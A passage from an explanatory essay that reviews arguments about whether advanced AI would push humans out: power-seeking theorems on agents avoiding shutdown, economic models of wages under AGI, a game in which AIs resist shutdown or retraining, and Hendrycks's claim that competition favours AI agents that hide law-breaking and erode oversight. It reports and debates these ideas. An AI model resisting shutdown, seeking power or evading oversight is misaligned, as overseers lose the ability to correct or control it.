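The theorem then compares how many reward functions make each choice best. Suppose an agent has to end up in one of three states, shutdown, room A or room B, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, so the agent does best to avoid it in the other four. If there were a thousand possible final states with different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a thousand.

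Turner and colleagues prove this more generally for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Suppose that one set of long-run futures contains a copy of another set, once we relabel the states, and that neither set shares states with the agent's remaining options. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards make the larger set optimal as make the smaller one optimal. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, but staying alive leaves thousands of futures open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones that have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

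The theorem assumes a finite world and an agent that acts optimally, which learned policies rarely do in complicated tasks. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and extends the result to many kinds of decision-making procedures.

Showing that a system would avoid shutdown falls far short of showing that it would remove people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands whether, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower other agents. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions, which a count of all the rearrangements of a reward function doesn't take into account.

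### Useful to have, but not always worth getting

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to inferring what an agent would do from what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to hoard resources or find a use for your atoms.

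Some people reply that acquiring resources would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there would be few is assuming something about its desires. This seems only partly right. The chance of failure and the energy an attack needs both depend on the agent's ability, and they matter for a very wide range of goals. In the example of the 1,100 watts, the controller would gain a reason to remove the person if it learned to do so for 2 units an hour instead of 20.

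Gallow also considers the case where we know nothing about a superintelligence's desires and treat them as random. In a one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Even odds are not very reassuring if one of the actions is killing everyone. But they come from assuming complete ignorance about the machine, so calling an action "instrumental" isn't enough to show that the machine would favour it.

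He does find that when there are more options or later choices, an agent with random desires tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, keep its desires the same, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

The bias against chance can be small. Suppose one action has a certain outcome and each of two others is a coin toss between two outcomes, with no outcome appearing twice. If the values of all five outcomes come from the same bell curve, the certain action is best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% without the bias. The average of two random values tends to be closer to the middle than a single value, so each coin toss is less often the best option. The biases can also conflict, since having more choices later can make the future less predictable. When a reader asked which would be stronger in one such case, Gallow replied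 that he had no idea.

Other philosophers question different parts of the thesis. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects even the bias towards keeping one's goals, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. If this is right, a machine would have less reason to fight people who wanted to reprogram it. But a machine that wants paperclips today can predict that reprogramming it would lead to fewer of them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Seizing a valley might promote paperclip production compared with doing nothing, but not compared with trading with the people who live there.

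### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent that pursues power may not pursue much of it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. A catastrophe would require a machine to pursue power so strongly that it was willing to disempower humanity permanently.

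A machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, in that it has a goal its designers would not want, but it is not much of a threat. Thorstad describes two ways that misalignment could be severe enough to make a machine dangerous. The machine might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so highly that the gains it could make outweigh that harm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may seek power without wiping out all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

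Thorstad then tests Turner's theorem by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. So either engineers could make machines safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland as much like being switched off. In the second case, we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states each choice leads to.

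He also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows how it might easily have turned out. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes most rearrangements favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. The danger from a machine therefore depends on which values its training is likely to produce.

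Thorstad thinks current language models give some grounds for optimism. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model's account of what it would do may not match what it does when it can act.

### Tarsney's partial defence

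Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, and tries to state that truth without assuming much about the agent or its world.

His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He considers a random agent that maximises expected utility. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no utility function. Such an agent almost never values every outcome equally.

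Suppose the agent can choose between positions A and B, and A gives it more power. How likely it is to choose A depends on what "more power" means.

| What "A gives more power" means | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | Is more likely to choose A than B |
| A's range of lotteries extends beyond B's in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
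| A offers every lottery that B does, and others, once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A's range extends beyond B's in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Is more likely to choose A than B |

These results also mean that an agent may accept some risk to gain power. If A's range extends beyond B's in every direction, any agent with preferences between outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to reach A. This partly answers Gallow's point about drawbacks, but it doesn't establish how large a risk the agent would take.

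Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be that none of these definitions applies. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are two positions and ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with a probability of 1/9. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/12, and each of the others has a probability of 1/12.

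An agent that is easy to please might give nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. It prefers the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers the second position, where its expected utility is 3/12 rather than 1/9. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about where its goals come from.

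The prediction is much stronger for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than having absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects most such agents to be tempted to seek it unless they can already expect very good results without it or trying to get it would sacrifice too much. If machines live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't control everything, he thinks we may be able to predict fairly little about what they would do from the usefulness of power.

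An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines people ordering a pizza together, all so meek that they would accept any topping anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does limit another's. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would have a reason to disempower others.

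Thorstad's 2026 paper does not answer Tarsney's argument. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow with a narrower claim about shutdown. If a machine must keep running for some time to achieve its goal, switching it off too early makes it less successful, whatever the goal is. This claim doesn't depend on imagining random desires. But *The Veto Variable* concedes to Gallow that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size gives us "an incentive, not a prediction". A machine fetching milk has a reason to stay on until it delivers the milk, but that reason may not be strong enough to make it lock the door against its owner.

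### How much of the indifference argument survives

The argument still works for a machine that is indifferent to people, always has a use for more resources and can take theirs while using few of its own. In the example of the 1,100 watts, such a machine removes the person whenever doing so takes less than 9 units an hour. Its motive comes from its goal, so the person is at risk even if Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't supply a motive.

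The claim that a superintelligence would probably be such a machine is much weaker. Turner's theorem relies on counting rearrangements of rewards, and Gallow and Tarsney assume random desires, but engineers do not pick a machine's goals at random. We would need evidence about what training produces to estimate how likely indifference is. That evidence might show that training reliably produces machines that care too little about people. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

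If nobody could resist the machine, it might lose very little by removing people, and Tarsney's result about near-absolute power would apply. If it had rivals, or if people could damage it, it could easily lose more than 9 units an hour by removing them.

The formal results also support some kinds of elimination more than others. According to them, a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would take one important decision away from people. The argument needs further steps to show that the machine has a reason to take people's farmland, and still more to show that it has a reason to kill them. A machine that copied itself to enough computers might make shutdown impossible while leaving everyone alive, fed and employed.

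## The view that trade would keep less efficient humans worth having

A person who is worse than a machine at every job can still be worth paying, because the machine can't do every job at once. Economists call this comparative advantage, and have used it for about two centuries to explain why rich countries trade with poor ones. Optimists can use it to answer the popular fear that AI would eliminate human activity, even if people are less productive at everything. But it shows only that both sides can gain from trade. People might still not gain enough to eat, and a machine might do better by taking what they have than by trading with them.

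### Worse at everything and still employed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an hour a machine can make 1,000 designs or 100 repairs, and a person can make 1 design or 2 repairs. The machine is better at both. But in the time each takes to make one repair, the machine could have made 10 designs and the person only half a design. The person therefore has the lower opportunity cost, and so the comparative advantage, in repairs.

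Any price between half a design and 10 designs per repair leaves both better off. At a price of 8, the person earns 16 designs for an hour's work of two repairs, instead of making 1 design alone. The machine pays 16 designs and saves enough time to make 20, so it gains 4. The person can't earn more than 20 designs an hour, because above 10 designs per repair the machine would do better to make the repairs itself.

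Now suppose engineers improve the machine until it can make 100,000 repairs an hour. It gives up only a hundredth of a design for each repair, so the person's 2 repairs an hour are worth almost nothing. The person now has a comparative advantage in designing, because they give up only 2 repairs to make a design, while the machine gives up 100. They do better to switch to designing, but they make only 1 design an hour, so they can earn at most the value of 1 design an hour.

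| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's cost of one repair | 10 designs | 0.01 designs |
| Person's comparative advantage | Repairs | Designs |
| Most the person can earn in an hour | 20 designs | 1 design |
| Subsistence wage | 5 designs | 5 designs |

If the person needs the value of 5 designs an hour to stay alive, they can live on their wages before the improvement but not after it, even though they have a comparative advantage in both cases.

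This result assumes that food still costs as much as before. If the improved machine had also made food a thousand times cheaper, the person could live very well on 1 design an hour. The outcome therefore depends on whether the things people need become cheap as fast as their work does. Food needs land and energy, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether these will stay scarce.

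### Limited computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could have well-paid work even if AI were better than them at everything. His example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because his hours are limited and he can use them to make deals. AI is similarly limited by compute, the processing power it runs on. People need time but no compute, a contrast that Econlib also draws.

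In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Smith would still have the human see the patient, because the AI engineer and the human doctor would then produce $2,200 together. If the AI saw the patient, the total would be $1,000 plus whatever the human doctor could make in another job, which Smith assumes is much less than $200.

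Many technologists told Smith that he didn't understand how cheap compute would become. He replied that more AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it on minor tasks would keep rising. He is right that the opportunity cost wouldn't fall to zero, but a person's wage also depends on how much compute it would take to replace them. In the repair example, an hour of the person's work saves 72 seconds of machine time before the improvement and 3.6 seconds after it. Machine time would then have to become five times as valuable, measured in food, for the person to afford subsistence again.

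Smith's argument also depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Compute is such a limit, but energy isn't, because people need it too. If making more compute took only energy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Smith doubts that energy is the only bottleneck. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something else must make chips hard to produce.

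When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had said good jobs were possible, not guaranteed. He also argued for laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. So his case for good wages may depend on politics as well as comparative advantage.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his original essay, makes the same criticism and adds practical ones. Explaining a job to a person might take longer than having an AI do it, and jobs might change faster than people could retrain. People might also waste valuable inputs. Few patients would want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, however busy the AI was. In the repair example, if each of the person's repairs wasted spare parts worth 10 designs, the machine wouldn't trade any designs for them even before the improvement.

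### Why people might do better than horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars still replaced most of them. Smith points out that horse feed was getting cheaper. However, city land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses became scarce. Once that land and time had more profitable uses, owners sent their horses to slaughter.

Some optimists think people are in a better position than horses were, because machines don't outdo people by the same amount at everything. Economists call two kinds of worker perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at a constant rate in every task. Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, since they were far better at nearly all the work horses did. The machine in the repair example starts out 1,000 times better than the person at designs but only 50 times better at repairs, so both can gain if the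 machine specialises in designs and the person in repairs.

People can also use new technology, which horses can't. A farm worker can drive a tractor and grow far more food than before. And people own the machines, so they can spend some of their new income on work they like other people to do, such as cooking, teaching or performing.

The first of these differences isn't enough to protect anyone's wages. After the improvement, the machine is 1,000 times better at designs and 50,000 times better at repairs. It is even further from being a perfect substitute for the person, yet the person earns too little to live on. Being able to use a tractor helps a worker only if a machine can't drive it more cheaply. Raising and training a new worker takes about twenty years, while a firm with spare hardware can copy a program in minutes.

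Ownership is a more important difference. Horses owned nothing, but a person with shares in AI companies might get richer as their own work became less valuable. Someone with only their labour to sell would be in much the same position as the horses.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages in the long run if machines could do all work. His first assumption is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. His second is that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit. For each type of work ω, the amount done is

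X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

where L(ω) is the human labour used, Q(ω) is the compute used, and α(ω) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. For physical work, he treats compute as a bundle that includes the energy for running machines.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to keep expanding for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price will rise without limit. Likely examples are feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

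Restrepo proves that machines would eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people might still do some of it alongside them. If a bottleneck job were left to people alone, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would soon be worth moving compute into that job. This is consistent with the textbook theory of comparative advantage, which requires only one of two trading countries to specialise. A very large country may produce both goods, and the machines in Restrepo's model correspond to the large country.

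Compute then sets the value of human work. For people who do the same bottleneck work as machines, wages tend towards

wage = value of one unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

In the repair example, this is the price of 72 seconds of machine time. People in supplementary jobs that firms had not automated would earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

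Wages would therefore stop rising with the size of the economy, and labour's share of total income would tend to zero. Wages need not fall for this to happen. If total wages stayed at 50 while output grew from 100 to 1,000,000, labour's share would drop from 50% to 0.005%.

Restrepo even argues that average wages would be higher than before AGI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before AGI, but the rest of the economy would lose whatever they now add to output. If the economy is already producing as much as it can, the move can't raise total output, so the workers must now add at least as much as they used to. In a competitive market, their wages equal what they add.

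This proof depends on several conditions:

- Markets are competitive, so workers receive the value of what they add.
- Doubling both labour and compute doubles output.
- Labour and compute are the only scarce resources.
- The earlier economy had no compute at all.

The result also covers only the total, so some workers could lose heavily. Restrepo expects pay to fall suddenly if better AI programs, rather than more compute, allow firms to automate. A worker with a scarce skill could lose the extra pay it earned as soon as a program could do the last of their tasks.

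The condition about scarce resources matters most here. If the workers in the AGI-free zone needed farmland, they would have to compete for it with the AGI economy, and the proof would fail. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He argues that the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise even if it didn't.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in their published response, *Discussion*. Today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with no automation doesn't show whether workers would gain from the rest of the transition. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth however capable AGI became, and the owners of AI might have enough political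 power to pay workers less than the value their work adds.

But Thompson and colleagues also give reasons to expect people to keep some work for a long time. Sports fans want to watch people struggle and win, so more compute might never replace an athlete. A task that can be automated may also still be cheaper for people to do. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The analysis covers only visual tasks, and it is evidence about how soon wages might change, not where they would end up.

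### A fixed supply of land and energy

Matthew Barnett reaches a gloomier conclusion in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and railways. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive and add up to no more than 1. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour:

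wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

Because *a* is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows enough to make up for it. Barnett treats AGI that can do any job as an enormous increase in labour. AGI might also help build factories and invent things, so he considers what happens if capital and technology grow too. The effect on wages then depends on whether the economy needs something that investment can't increase, such as land.

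Suppose, with invented exponents, that labour has an exponent of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1.

| What changes | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour grows 1,000-fold | 6% |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold | 50% |
| Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold, and technology doubles | 100% |
| Labour, capital and land grow 1,000-fold | 100% |

So better technology can offset the shortage of land, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, adding more machines would push wages down.

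Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a natural floor. If they fell below subsistence, people starved, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. With AGI, the floor would be the cost of running a machine. Barnett expects this to be lower, partly because people get tired and lose concentration, so a machine could do more work with the same energy. If a machine could do a job for less than the cost of a person's food, the wage would fall below what people need to survive, and they could be pushed out of work even if no AI system objected to their needs.

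Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These numbers reflect his judgement, rather than the formula's output, about how long technology could keep wages up and whether regulations or a preference for human service might protect some jobs.

He and Restrepo both expect competition from machines to limit what people can earn, but their conclusions differ. Restrepo's main result assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources, so in the long run each extra unit of compute adds about the same amount to output. The value of compute therefore settles at a constant, and so do wages. If land is also essential and its supply is fixed, each new unit of compute has less land to work with and adds less to output. Without better technology, the value of compute keeps falling, and wages fall too.

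Restrepo's point about total income still matters in Barnett's scenario, because landowners would gain as land became scarcer. Barnett is broadly optimistic. He thinks people could live comfortably on income from investments, government benefits and charity, even if they earned almost nothing from work. Those without assets would depend on other people's willingness to support them. Barnett also warns that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

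### When taking pays better than trading

Assets protect people only if nobody powerful takes them away. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the AI-safety institute he helped to found, that comparative advantage gives a powerful machine no reason to respect anyone's property. He points out that it didn't make peaceful trade with Native Americans the most profitable choice for Europeans, because "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." The standard examples of comparative advantage assume that the workers will exist whatever anyone does, so they leave out the option of using the workers' food and land for something else.

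Suppose that in the repair example, the person owns the land that feeds them, and the machine could use that land to gain 5 designs an hour. The machine could trade with the person, paying four-fifths of what their work is worth. It could remove them and take the land. Or it could leave them enough land to feed themselves and force them to work for nothing.

| What the machine does | Gain per hour if the person's work is worth 20 designs | Gain per hour if it is worth 1 design |
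|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 | 0.2 |
| Removes the person and takes the land | 5 | 5 |
| Forces the person to work | 20 | 1 |

If the machine loses nothing by using force, trade is its worst choice in both cases. It does best to keep the person alive and take everything they produce when their work is worth 20 designs, and to remove them when their work is worth only 1.

The resources that force uses up can change this. In the first case, trade is the machine's best option if forcing the person to work would use up more than 16 designs an hour and removing them would use up more than 1. In the second case, the thresholds are 0.8 for forced labour and 4.8 for removal. So a person who produces more than their land would is worth keeping alive, but whether they stay free depends on how hard it is to coerce them.

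Yudkowsky's argument shows that people can't rely on comparative advantage alone, since they have a comparative advantage in both columns of the table. It doesn't show which case we would be in. The table also assumes that the machine is indifferent to the person.

### Why people don't trade with ants

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) disputes a common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. On this argument, ants have nothing we want, and if they did we could take it. Grace thinks this is wrong about ants, because they could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects away from crops, or mend cracks that people can't reach, and we can't get most of this work from them by force.

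She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. She guesses $5 a day, since they might want a little more than subsistence. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for that price, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

Grace thinks the real obstacle to trading with ants is the lack of any shared language. Nobody can explain to a colony which job needs doing or what the pay would be, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise. Even a very simple message could benefit both sides, such as an offer to leave honey in the garden if the ants left the house. AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

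Grace concedes that people might eventually have less to offer a machine than ants could offer us, because ants can do things we can't. But she notes that even a creature with no useful skills can make a deal by moving out of the way, which saves the stronger side the trouble of killing it. A machine that wanted a valley might offer to spare the people living there if they left. They would survive, but they would need somewhere else to live.

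### Contracts with machines

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the law could make trade more attractive than force. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI systems that have different goals from ours, can plan strategically and are roughly as capable as people. Under current law, such a system is property. If its goals are wrong, the company that owns it has a strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist.

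They model this as a game in which people and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The first number in each cell is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to AIs.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore AIs | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

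Whatever the AIs do, people get more by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if the AIs attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs don't. The AIs face the same payoffs, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and only the order of the payoffs matters for this result.

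To solve this problem, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People and AIs could then make many small deals that courts could enforce, such as a company giving an AI compute in return for a cancer treatment. Each deal would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future deals. A promise not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody would be left to sue if one side destroyed the other. Giving AIs a right not to be shut down wouldn't reliably solve it either, since they would have no reason to trust people to keep honouring that right.

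With the payoffs in the table, a side that expects peace would gain 2,000 by attacking. If future trade were worth more than 2,000 to each side, and an attack by either would end it, each would do better to keep the peace as long as it expected the other to. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to strike first, since it would get 1,000 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable if each side trusts the other, but mutual suspicion could still start a war.

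Property would also give AIs something to lose. An AI that expects its owner to shut it down has little reason to fear further punishment, but one with savings and contracts could be fined. Salib and Goldstein see this as the basis for imposing other legal duties on AIs.

Their proposal works only if people have enough to offer. They expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than many others expect, but they accept that a machine that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. In the game, trade would be worth less than 2,000 to such a machine, and attacking would again be its best choice. The proposal is therefore most promising while AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still have something to lose in a conflict.

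The same property rights that would give AIs a reason not to kill people could also make Barnett's problem worse, by letting AIs outbid people for land and energy. Smith lists AI that owns its own means of production among the things that could undermine his optimism.

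## The view that competition, not a machine's drive, would push people out

Suppose two banks offer the same loans. One has a person read each application and answer within two days, and the other uses an AI system that answers within a minute. If borrowers prefer the quick answer, the first bank has to automate or lose customers, and its loan officers lose their say over who gets a loan, even if no person or AI system wanted that to happen.

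On this view, people would be pushed out even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked, because firms and states that wait for human judgement lose to those that don't. Human slowness matters more here than it did for the indifferent optimiser, which would take people's land however fast they worked. The view resembles Wozniak's prediction about companies, except that managers remove people, rather than the AI systems themselves.

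### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human labour and thought. If AI replaced that labour, these systems would no longer depend on people, and people would be less able to steer them. They call the result gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, though no AI system seizes power.

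In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and labour income about 60%. Firms supply goods such as coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and firms would serve whoever received it. A firm that kept strict human oversight would also fall behind rivals that let AI choose suppliers and investments. AI systems can be copied, don't tire, and don't require minimum wages or social security contributions. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and firms may stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which would make people less competitive even before the machines arrive.

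Their argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly read most of what circulates, a destructive ideology could outlast the communities it harmed. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

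Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights, and it meant that police officers could refuse an order. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated its police would have less reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, since Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

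Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to repair another moves the problem. For instance, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would be less dependent on citizens' taxes and so have less need to listen to them. Citizens would rely on its payments and have little to bargain with.

They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy and make few of its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction. Relative disempowerment requires only the competitive pressure described above, while absolute disempowerment also requires the scarcity behind Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence, and governments that do nothing about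 it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That is a big assumption, because customers who lose their incomes stop buying, and voters who lose their jobs may elect someone who promises to stop the data centres.

### Selection against leisure

Bostrom had described a more extreme version two decades earlier. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) imagines that people can upload their minds to run as software, and make copies. Some uploads start renting abilities they used to have, such as arithmetic and language, from different suppliers, and eventually pay an "executive module" to run their lives. Uploads that prefer to do things for themselves lose out to these more efficient competitors. The economy might end up full of intricate, highly capable systems that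 are not conscious. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, because nobody would be left to benefit from its wealth.

In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. They do repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom argues that competition is much milder today than it would be among uploads because people are not adapted to their present circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, and hardly anyone does. Because people have few children and raise them slowly, the economy has grown faster than the population, which leaves income to spend on parties and poetry. An upload population could double in days. If nobody limited the copying, numbers would rise until the average upload earned barely enough to pay for its hardware, and one that spent a tenth of its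 time dancing might not earn enough.

He doubts that play would survive as a signal of quality, as the peacock's tail has, because uploads wouldn't reproduce sexually and could hire auditors to certify their abilities much more cheaply. He wants to undermine the assumption that we can rely on evolution to produce things we value, and he doesn't predict either scenario.

### What emulated workers would keep

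The economist Robin Hanson reaches a milder conclusion from similar premises. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", which are emulations of particular human brains. Competition pushes their wages close to subsistence, and they spend much of their time working. But Hanson expects that ems could have excellent entertainment in their leisure hours and a comfortable retirement once they were no longer competitive, according to passages quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib. Ems also seem to sleep. A reader's comment under the review describes most of them as "supposedly working or sleeping all the time", and Hanson's reply doesn't dispute it.

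Ems keep their need for rest because each em is a copy of a whole brain. When another reader suggested removing ems' self-awareness, Hanson answered that we don't know of any such part that could be cut out while leaving the rest working. The same is presumably true of the need for rest. So even under fierce competition, workers may keep sleep and leisure if they function worse without them. This counts against Bostrom's scenario of separate modules, but only while brains remain hard to take apart. It also doesn't protect people competing with machines that never needed rest.

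Biological people can't earn wages in Hanson's scenario. They live away from the em cities, mostly on their investments.

### Does natural selection apply to AI systems?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the evolutionary argument to AI itself. Natural selection can act on any population, biological or not, whose members vary, pass on some of their traits, and differ in how well they spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies give them different goals and constraints, copy the designs that work, and abandon the rest.

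Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that gain influence at people's expense, whether or not they have anything like a selfish motive. For example, he compares an AI agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can and more, so it will sometimes make more money, and companies will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts even helpful behaviour as selfish if it reduces human control, as when an AI helps engineers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor.

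On this view, competition between firms gradually reduces human oversight. Managers check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months of finding nothing to correct, they stop to save time. Then they give it vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire people. Firms that refuse to do this lose to firms that do.

A serious weakness in the analogy with evolution is that people do most of the selecting, as they did when they bred dogs from wolves that didn't bite their owners. Caplan makes this point about ems, asking why employers wouldn't mainly copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He expects selection to produce docile workers, while Hendrycks expects selfish ones. Which of them is right depends largely on what buyers can observe. Customers who see only an agent's profits will end up rewarding undetected law-breaking, but those who can inspect its methods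 can select against it.

Variation among AI systems may also be limited. If a few developers supply most of the world's AI, their choices matter more than competition among millions of agents. Hendrycks describes a similar case, in which one well-meaning laboratory dominates the market, but thinks it highly improbable.

How strong would the pressure have to be? Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms that let AI decide everything grow by 8% a year and firms that insist on human review grow by 5%. If the ratio of the first group's size to the second's is *r*₀ now, then after *t* years it is

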